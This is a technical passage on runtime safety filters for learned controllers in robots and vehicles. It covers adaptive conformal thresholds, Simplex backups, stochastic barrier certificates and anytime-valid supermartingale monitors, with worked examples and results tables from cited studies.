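3. Count a miss if S(t) exceeds the current margin q(t). Lower the working level a(t) after a miss and raise it otherwise, as in standard adaptive conformal inference.
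4. Set the new margin to the value that a share 1 − a(t+1) of all recorded errors stay within.
5. Score the task policy's next action. If the score is at least q(t+1) + 0.98ε + 0.02·l(t+1), where ε is a small constant, take the action. Otherwise let the backup act for this step.

With an error-rate threshold of 20% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. Suppose the level is 0.2, the margin is 0.3, an obstacle is 5 units away, and the network scored the last action at 2. The new image gives V = 1.5, so R is 1.57 and the error is 0.43, which is a miss. The level falls to 0.16, and the margin moves from the 80th percentile of recorded errors to the 84th, say from 0.3 to 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the next action needs a score of about 0.70, whereas the fixed filter would accept 0.1. If the level falls to about zero, the margin becomes infinite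 and the backup takes over regardless of the score.

The first test used a simulated Dubins car, which cannot stop or reverse and is controlled only by steering. The car had to reach a goal five times in an area with two obstacles, which its task policy ignored. In three of the four scenarios, random disturbances that were absent from training changed its speed, its steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A low-scoring step is one where the learned value is at or below ε.

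| Disturbance | Low-scoring steps, no filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Every run reached the goal five times. But the adaptive filter used the backup at least 40% more often in every scenario, so a higher fixed threshold might have done as well.

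The second test gives better evidence for adapting the threshold. In this test, a car drives among fixed hazards and movable cubes in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Low-scoring steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
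| Adaptive, error rate 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, error rate 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, error rate 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At 20%, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many low-scoring steps as the fixed one and used the backup slightly less, so it must have switched at better moments. However, all the filters reduced the car's goal count by about four-fifths.

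### Which steps the error rate covers

The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the share of all steps on which the next learned value falls below the filter's computed bound is at most the threshold α. Huriot and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to the steps on which the task policy acts, but this does not follow, because the backup acts on every step with an infinite margin, and on those steps the value can never fall below the bound.

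If the task policy acts on a share p of steps, the theorem guarantees only that its error rate on those steps is at most α/p. In the Safety Gymnasium test with α = 20%, p was about 58%, so the limit was about 35%. If every finite margin fails, as in the example of the pedestrians who keep speeding up, the same α lets the task policy act on only one step in five, and it is wrong every time, although the error rate over all steps is still 20%.

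A long quiet period can also delay the filter's response, as with the crowd around the street performer, but here the delay has no upper limit. Under the printed rule, the margin is zero whenever the level is above 1, yet each step without an overestimate still raises the level. A thousand such steps would raise it from 0.2 to 10.2. The margin would then stay at zero through at least 230 overestimates in a row, and the long-run error rate would still be within 20%. A noisy network will rarely go that long without an overestimate, but shorter quiet periods also cause delays, though shorter ones.

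The backup policy has not been proven safe either. Huriot and colleagues describe it as the safest policy available, and it relies on the same learned score. Switching to the backup earlier may not help, because the filters that switched earliest in the experiment by Tabbara and colleagues failed most often.

### A score that agrees with itself

The filter records errors as differences between two learned values, so an error can be zero when both values are wrong. Suppose the car on the wet road is closing at 40 with a gap of 13, and the task policy proposes to coast for 0.1 seconds. The gap will be 9, so the network scores the action at 9 − 8 = 1. The car coasts, the new observation gives a score of exactly 1, and the recorded error is zero. But with brakes of 80, the car now needs a gap of 10 to stop, so it is already too close by the time braking reveals the error.

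In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal produced this failure in simulation. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and learned a safety score from its predictions. They then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The error in Adaptive Conformal Filtering stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so the threshold did not rise, and the car hit an obstacle.

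Their own filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. The adaptive rule turns these distances into a radius. The filter then searches the latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and compares this value with a fixed switching threshold. In the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply and the car steered away in time.

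A very large ball would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius. In their simulated robot-arm test, they took from each of 100 calibration runs the distance that 90% of its steps stayed within, and set the cap to cover 95% of these distances. An error exceeds the capped radius only if it exceeds either the adaptive radius or the cap, so the two error rates add up. With probability at least 95%, the share of such steps is at most

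20% + 10% + 17/T

after T steps. On the physical arm, with 30 calibration runs and looser settings, the corresponding limit is 45% + 17/T, with probability 75%. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, that allows errors on 56% of steps. The cap also brings back the assumption that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which a slippery zone missing from those runs violates.

The physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures with each of four filters, for 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, Adaptive Conformal Filtering prevented few failures, while the new filter still prevented most of those it had prevented under normal conditions. When the camera images were out of date, the best competing filter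 prevented half as many failures as the new one. The search raised computing time from about 17 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits the control cycle. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

### Responding to the severity of a violation

The standard rule adjusts the threshold by the same amount after a near miss as after a serious crash. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the adjustment depend on the damage. It also defines violations by a known function h of the measured state, where h is negative when the system breaks its constraint, so its bounds apply to real violations rather than to low scores from a network.

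A learned model predicts h after each possible action, and the controller may choose only actions whose prediction is at least the current margin q. Let e(t) be 1 if the prediction error exceeds q and 0 otherwise. Let c(t) be the cost of the violation, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible. The update is

L(t) = e(t) · (1 + β · c(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + η(α − L(t))

where η is the step size and β sets the weight on severity. With β = 0 this is the standard rule. For α = 10%, η = 0.01 and β = 100, a step without a miss raises the level by 0.001. A miss that causes no violation lowers it by 0.009, one with a violation of cost 0.01 lowers it by 0.019, and one with a violation of cost 0.5 lowers it by 0.509. If the level was 0.1 before a violation of cost 0.5, the margin then stays at its maximum for about 400 steps.

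In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average cost per step is at most α/β. The controller chooses an action with a predicted h of at least q, so if h turns out negative, the prediction error was larger than q. Every violation is therefore also a miss. Summing the updates as usual shows that the average of L converges to α. L is at least 1 at every violation, which gives the first bound, and at least β · c(t) at every step, which gives the second. For α = 10% and β = 100, the average cost is at most 0.001.

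A large β weakens the short-run guarantee because one severe violation can push the level far below zero. With these settings, the violation rate after T steps can exceed 10% by up to 111/T, compared with 11/T under the standard rule. After 1,000 steps, the limits are about 21% and 11%.

The strongest assumption is that the controller always has an allowed action, even at the maximum margin M. Because M is also an upper limit on the prediction error, any action with a predicted h of at least M satisfies the constraint. The theorem therefore assumes that every state the system reaches has a safe action for which the model predicts an h of at least M. Wu and colleagues suggest that emergency braking or hovering can provide such an action, but this would have to be proved.

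The tests make mistakes easy to correct. In their version of MountainCar, a standard task with a car in a valley, the speed limit is 0.05 and full force changes the car's speed by about 0.3 in one step, so the controller can undo almost any mistake at once. The controller earns reward for speed, which conflicts with the limit. The table shows results for this task from one run of 10,000 steps per setting.

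| Rule | Error-rate threshold α | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task reward × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | 2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | 1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | 1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.00007 | 1.88 |

At the same threshold, the cost-aware rule had far fewer violations and a much lower cost. But the standard rule at 1% did better than the cost-aware rule at 10% on all three measures, so in this task an engineer could get much the same benefit by using the standard rule with a stricter threshold. The cost-aware rule still has the advantage of an explicit limit on cost. With α = 10%, the measured cost was 79% of that limit.

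### Mixed results in cruise control

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested several filters on trained policies that stayed fixed. The policies perform adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Most of the filters predict the next state with up to eight models of the car, which differ in mass, road slope and engine response. They then choose the action closest to the policy's that keeps a safety margin in every model used. An episode counts as safe if there is no collision and the gap never falls below 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

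| Filter | Safe, of 180 episodes | Safe, of 2,400 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1,001 |
| Standard adaptive rule | 143 | 2,137 |
| Static margin of 0.092 | 144 | 2,133 |
| Zhou and colleagues' adaptive filter | 161 | 2,262 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 164 | 2,287 |
| Barrier filter with all eight models, no calibrated margin | 170 | 2,375 |

No filtered run ended in a collision, so the unsafe episodes are those in which the vehicle followed too closely. The static margin of 0.092 is the 90th percentile of 500 prediction errors recorded in advance. The prediction model assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so the error jumps to about 0.4 when that vehicle brakes hard. The standard rule could only select from the 500 recorded errors, whose 95th percentile was 0.096, so it usually had no suitable margin available. Zhou and colleagues' filter uses recent errors and never lets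 the margin fall below 0.092. The fixed margin of 0.45 was large enough from the start.

On another set of 180 episodes, Zhou and colleagues let the standard rule use recent errors too. The standard rule kept 157 episodes safe, their own filter kept 158, and a fixed margin chosen on separate development runs kept 162. These differences are too small to rank the three methods.

Improving the model would probably help more than adapting the margin. When Zhou and colleagues reanalyzed recorded runs, accounting for the vehicle ahead braking or accelerating, the largest prediction error fell from about 0.4 to 0.0035. They did not test a filter with this improved model.

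They claim no closed-loop guarantee. Even their bound for a single step holds only with a margin of 0.166 and only if the fallback, full braking, also meets the constraints. In a version with that margin, full braking violated a constraint in at least one model on 812 of 90,000 steps. Changing the margin also changes the runs, which can invalidate the calibration, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues showed for barrier filters.

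### Keeping a verified backup separate

The Simplex architecture lets a designer avoid relying on a learned backup. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a verified safety controller, and verified logic for switching between them. ASTM's *F3269 21* (2021), a standard practice for aircraft, similarly uses a safety monitor that disengages a misbehaving function and starts a recovery function.

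For the car, the safety controller is full braking. The learned controller can propose any action. If tests show that the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 80 on any road, the switching logic allows an action only if the car can still stop at that deceleration afterwards. When the car is closing at 40, it may coast for 0.1 seconds only if the gap is at least 14, because coasting uses 4 and stopping then takes 10. An adaptive filter can be added as long as it can only make the car brake earlier. If the filter is miscalibrated, the car brakes too often or loses some of its extra caution, but the verified check still applies.

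The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise separates choosing a plan from deciding which commands the robot may execute. It recommends reporting false alarms and successful recoveries along with task success, since a filter can avoid accidents by stopping the robot all the time.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a recovery controller for machines driven at their physical limits. They compute a tube of states around a reference trajectory in which the recovery controller shrinks the distance d to that trajectory at a rate γ. If the switch happens at time τ inside the tube, then at every later time t

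d(t) ≤ exp(−γ(t − τ)) · d(τ)

At a rate of 0.5 per second, the distance at least halves every 1.4 seconds. Every state in the tube is safe, so the machine stays safe after the switch. The theorem holds for any learned controller, but it applies only from the switch onward. The monitor therefore has to trigger the switch before the machine leaves the tube, and a sudden skid might not leave enough time. In rain tests, the system repeatedly brought a full-size racing car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip.

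Statistical alarms are harder to fit into this design. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) use several networks to predict a pedestrian's path. When the networks disagree too much, the car switches to a planner that avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. The car never collided in their simulations, including those in which the pedestrian ran straight at it.

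Conformal calibration limits how often ordinary behaviour triggers the alarm, but not how often the alarm misses unusual behaviour. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, a filter based on disagreement between networks gave no warning before the collision. The switching logic in a Simplex design would also check whether the backup planner still has a safe path, which the alarm that Contreras and colleagues use does not do.

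Designers must also decide when the backup should take over from a controller that is still trying to recover. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that a shield which puts a spacecraft into safe-hold mode and keeps it there can suppress even a capable learned controller. The remedy is a recovery deadline calibrated by the split conformal rule, which limits how often the shield interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded. If the rule gives a deadline of 40 seconds at the 5% level, the shield waits that long before stepping in. In the study, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover. Showing that safe-hold mode can still save the spacecraft after 40 seconds of failed recovery requires a separate proof or tests of the backup itself.

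## Barrier certificates for random systems, checked while the system runs

A Simplex design needs a worst case, such as the weakest brakes on any road. For wind or slipping wheels, the worst case is often so bad that no controller could keep the system safe, but an engineer may know how likely each disturbance is. A barrier certificate for a random system uses these likelihoods to put an upper limit on the probability that the closed loop ever enters the failure set.

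### A function that does not rise on average

The certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in the failure set.
- From any state x outside the failure set, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x).

A high value of B means danger, whereas the barrier functions in safety filters are high in safe states. If the three properties hold, the probability of ever failing is at most the value of B at the start.

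Suppose the delivery robot is x metres from its charging point, where it stops, and there is a staircase 10 metres from that point. Each step takes the robot 1 metre closer to the charging point with probability 3/4, and otherwise it slips back 1 metre. Take B(x) = 3^(x − 10), which is 1 at the stairs. A forward step divides B by 3 and a slip multiplies it by 3, so the expected next value is

(3/4) · B(x)/3 + (1/4) · 3B(x) = B(x)

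From 6 metres, the robot falls down the stairs with probability at most 3⁻⁴ = 1/81, or about 1.2%, however long it runs. This bound is almost exactly the true probability. The function x/10 also has all three properties, but it gives a bound of 60%, so a valid certificate can still give a nearly useless bound.

To see why the bound holds, suppose we run many such robots and freeze each one when it reaches the stairs. The average of B over all the robots starts at 1/81 and cannot rise. Since B is 1 at the stairs and never negative, at most 1 in 81 robots can be there after any number of steps. Jean Ville published the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. If a quantity is never negative, never rises on average and starts at m, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most m/L. Such a quantity is called a nonnegative supermartingale.

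### Learning the certificate

For most closed loops with a neural controller, nobody can guess a formula for B, so designers train a second network as the certificate. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used an early version to prove that a random system settles at its target, but it had no failure set. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) added one. Its certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the failure set. At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed amount at the next step.

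V must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p) before the system can fail, so Ville's inequality limits the failure probability to 1 − p. Because V also falls steadily in expectation and cannot drop below zero, the system eventually reaches the target or fails, with probability 1. So from any of the starting states, the probability that it reaches the target without failing first is at least p, with no limit on how long it takes.

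As with Lyapunov functions, training on counterexamples alternates with verification. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks that the expected decrease in V at each grid point exceeds τK, where τ is the grid spacing and K bounds how fast the two sides of the condition can change between points. Because V is a neural network, its expected value has no simple formula. The verifier therefore divides the range of the disturbance into cells, bounds V on each cell by bound propagation, and averages the bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. A finer grid lowers the required margin, but the number of points grows quickly with the number of state variables.

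The table gives the highest probability of arriving safely that Žikelić and colleagues could prove on three small tasks. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit.

| Task | New certificate | 2021 certificate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two state variables | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering past two obstacles | 90.4% | No proof |

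These proofs allow failure in up to 7–10% of runs, hundreds of times the 0.01% that Lin and Bansal certified by simulation. But the proofs cover every starting state, not just a randomly drawn one, and they need no sampled runs. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues began with three barely trained controllers and could not certify any of them while the controllers stayed fixed. When training could also change the controllers, they proved success probabilities of at least 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still nothing for the pendulum.

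Higher probabilities are harder to prove because V has to be steeper. For p = 99%, V must rise from 1 to 100, which raises K and requires a finer grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses the logarithm of V, which rises only from 0 to 4.6. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to continuous time, and its examples include a neural controller for a randomly disturbed pendulum. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers requirements on behaviour that never ends, such as returning to a charging point again and again, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) continues this line of work. Scaling to larger systems remains the main obstacle. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025)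 calls the need for scalable methods acute and describes an alternative that replaces the exact verifier with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples.

### Betting against the certificate

These proofs all assume that the designer has the right distribution for the disturbance. Suppose the floor is wet and the delivery robot slips half the time. From 6 metres, it now reaches the stairs with probability 60%, but B still gives 1.2%. The robot slips a quarter of the time even on a dry floor, so a single slip doesn't show that there is a problem, and a monitor has to add up the evidence from many steps.

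One way to do this is to bet against the claim that the certificate still holds. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Before each step it picks a number λ ≥ 0, using only what it has seen so far, and after the step it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ · (B(next state) − B(current state))

with λ small enough that the stake cannot become negative. If the certificate holds, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the stake is itself a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it ever grows a hundredfold with probability at most 1%. An alarm that sounds at 100 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% over the whole run, however often anyone looks at the stake. An ordinary 1% significance test, repeated after every step, has no such limit, because each new look adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call a stake of this kind an e-process and the resulting test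 anytime-valid.

For the robot, setting λ = 0.5/B(x) means that a slip doubles the stake and a forward step cuts it by a third. On the dry floor, the average factor per step is exactly 1. On the wet floor, the stake typically needs about 32 steps to grow a hundredfold, but the robot reaches either the charging point or the stairs after 24 steps on average. If it slips four times in a row, it falls when the stake is only 16. With the bolder choice λ = 1/B(x), the stake always equals B(x) divided by B's starting value. This ratio never exceeds 81, so the alarm never sounds. This monitor still satisfies the 1% limit, as does any monitor that never sounds an alarm, because the limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed or late ones.

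How fast the stake can grow also depends on what the designer knows about the system. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it usually moves 0.01 closer, but a quarter of the time it slips back by 0.01. The certificate is the distance, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. If the designer knows only that distance is never negative, a slip at distance 5 can raise the stake by at most 0.2%, and a hundredfold rise would take 49,500 slips in a row. If the designer also knows the step size, a slip can multiply the stake by 1.75, and nine slips in a row are enough for a hundredfold rise.

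In the same example, a hill makes slips more likely between distances 7 and 3. Even a slight hill makes the certificate false, because the distance then falls by less than 0.005 per step. The robot still reaches the target with probability 1 as long as it slips less than half the time, so an alarm would be correct about the certificate even though the robot was going to arrive. Because the hill affects only part of the route, Giacobbe and colleagues start new bets during the run and base them mainly on recent steps and nearby states, which they found improves detection of local violations.

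### Alarms on a robot arm

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, set λ to the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, capped at the smaller of 1/B(x) and 100. Older changes count for less. Without discounting, the sum would be the total change since the start, and an early fall in B could hide a later rise. When B has mostly been falling, the monitor does not bet, so it keeps the evidence it has.

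The monitor was tested with a 5% false-alarm limit on runs of up to 400 steps, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starts. For two valid certificates, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any start. Two other certificates were false. The first became false when an extra push began at step 100. The second was a network trained on samples, and a calculation refuted it at a single state, where B was at most 0.127 but its expected next value was at least 0.132. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starts for the first and 79% for the second. With λ fixed at 1/B(x), these figures were 18% and 24%.

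Many alarms still came late or not at all. For the false neural certificate, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level. Without a monitor, 43% of runs entered the failure set. With a version of the monitor that demanded more evidence early in the run, stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 23%. In the system with the extra push, the same version raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them entered the failure set.

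Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a pre-trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a certificate for each of three tasks on 20 fault-free runs but did not prove it valid. Then they introduced faults, such as rotating the commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as a failure if the arm left a box around its workspace. The alarm stopped the arm, and the alarm level could change during the 300 steps of a run.

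| Alarm level | False-alarm limit | Failures in 180 faulty runs | Median warning, when the alarm came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 | – |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 | 2.6 s |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 | 3.2 s |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 | 2.5 s |

The best result came from the setting with the weakest limit on false alarms. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The monitor tended to miss the fastest failures, in which the arm left the box within two seconds. Stopping the arm did not help it complete the task, which it did in only 10 of the 180 faulty runs. Cao and colleagues then used data from three extra runs for each fault and task to correct the commands. With these corrections, the arm completed the task in 101 of the 180 runs and left the box once.

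The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, because the stake returns to 1 at the start of each run. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day with a 5% limit could average five false alarms a day. The operator can instead share one 5% limit among all future runs, for example by halving the allowance with each run, but by the tenth run the stake would have to grow more than 20,000-fold to trigger an alarm.

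### Certifying a smaller margin

A similar bet can show that a controller is more cautious than it needs to be. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, apply it to a barrier filter that predicts the next state with an imperfect model. With h as its barrier function, the filter accepts an action only if

predicted next h ≥ (1 − γ) · (current h) + c

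where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 and c is a margin for model error. If the real h falls short of its prediction by at most c, the barrier condition holds without the margin, and the system stays safe for that step. The filter starts with a margin that the designer knows is large enough for any error. It then tries to certify smaller ones while the robot drives.

For each smaller margin, the bet is against the claim that the shortfall exceeds c with probability at least α at every step. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λα after a step without an exceedance and by 1 − λ(1 − α) after a step with one. For α = 10% and λ = 0.5, the factors are 1.05 and 0.55. With a 5% limit on false certification, the margin passes when the stake reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances. Each exceedance cancels the gain from about 12 steps without one, so a margin with a true exceedance probability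 of 5% typically takes about 180 steps to pass.

One run tests all candidate margins together. A larger margin never passes later than a smaller one, so a single limit on false certification covers them all. The method needs no calibration runs, and the controller may change during the test, because the bet uses only the probability of an exceedance given what has happened so far. The conformal method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needed a fresh set of runs after every change of margin.

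### From past steps to the next one

A certified margin had an exceedance probability below α at some step during its test, but it may since have risen above α. In an example with simulated share prices, a margin passed on day 725 and its exceedance probability later rose above α again. Trakas and colleagues therefore set α below the risk threshold for an exceedance at the next step, for example at 25% when the threshold is 30%. The filter may use the margin only while a separate bound shows that the probability has risen by at most 5 percentage points since any step of the test.

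This bound adds up the possible effects of changes in the state, the action and the disturbance's distribution. The designer has to know how large each effect can be. In the main simulations, the distribution could change by 0.05 percentage points per step, so in the simplest version that change alone used up the buffer within 100 steps of the start of a test. New tests began every 50 steps so that new certificates could replace expired ones.

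The table compares filters for a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs each. The limit on false certification was 20%. Quantile tracking adjusts the margin after each step and, like adaptive conformal inference, controls only the long-run error rate.

| Filter | Average margin, relative to the known safe one | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the exceedance probability passed 30% |
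|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, simplest buffer calculation | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, most detailed buffer calculation | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The most detailed version was almost as fast as quantile tracking and kept the exceedance probability within 30% at every step of every run. The simplest version gained almost nothing. The two differ only in how tightly they bound the rise in the exceedance probability. Both use the obstacle layout and assume that the disturbance is equally likely to push in any direction, but the detailed version calculates the effect separately for each margin and its nearby obstacles.

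In another setting, removing the buffer let the exceedance probability pass 30% in 5.5% of maze runs and 16% of corridor runs. When the disturbance's distribution could change ten times as fast, these figures rose to 12% and 20%. Restoring the buffer prevented every such case, but when the distribution could change faster, the filter then used the known safe margin almost all the time.

The guarantee for a whole mission is much weaker than the per-step guarantee. With a 20% limit on false certification and a 30% threshold per step, the theorem's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. In the simulations, no robot with a certified margin touched an obstacle, probably because the largest disturbance was only one or two centimetres and most exceedances did little harm.

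A useful bound would require a far lower threshold per step. One maze mission takes about 250 steps, or less than a minute. To keep the total risk from exceedances below 10% over that many steps, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%. Even with the largest possible bet and no buffer, certifying a margin at that level with 95% confidence would take about 7,100 steps, or 24 minutes of driving, without an exceedance.
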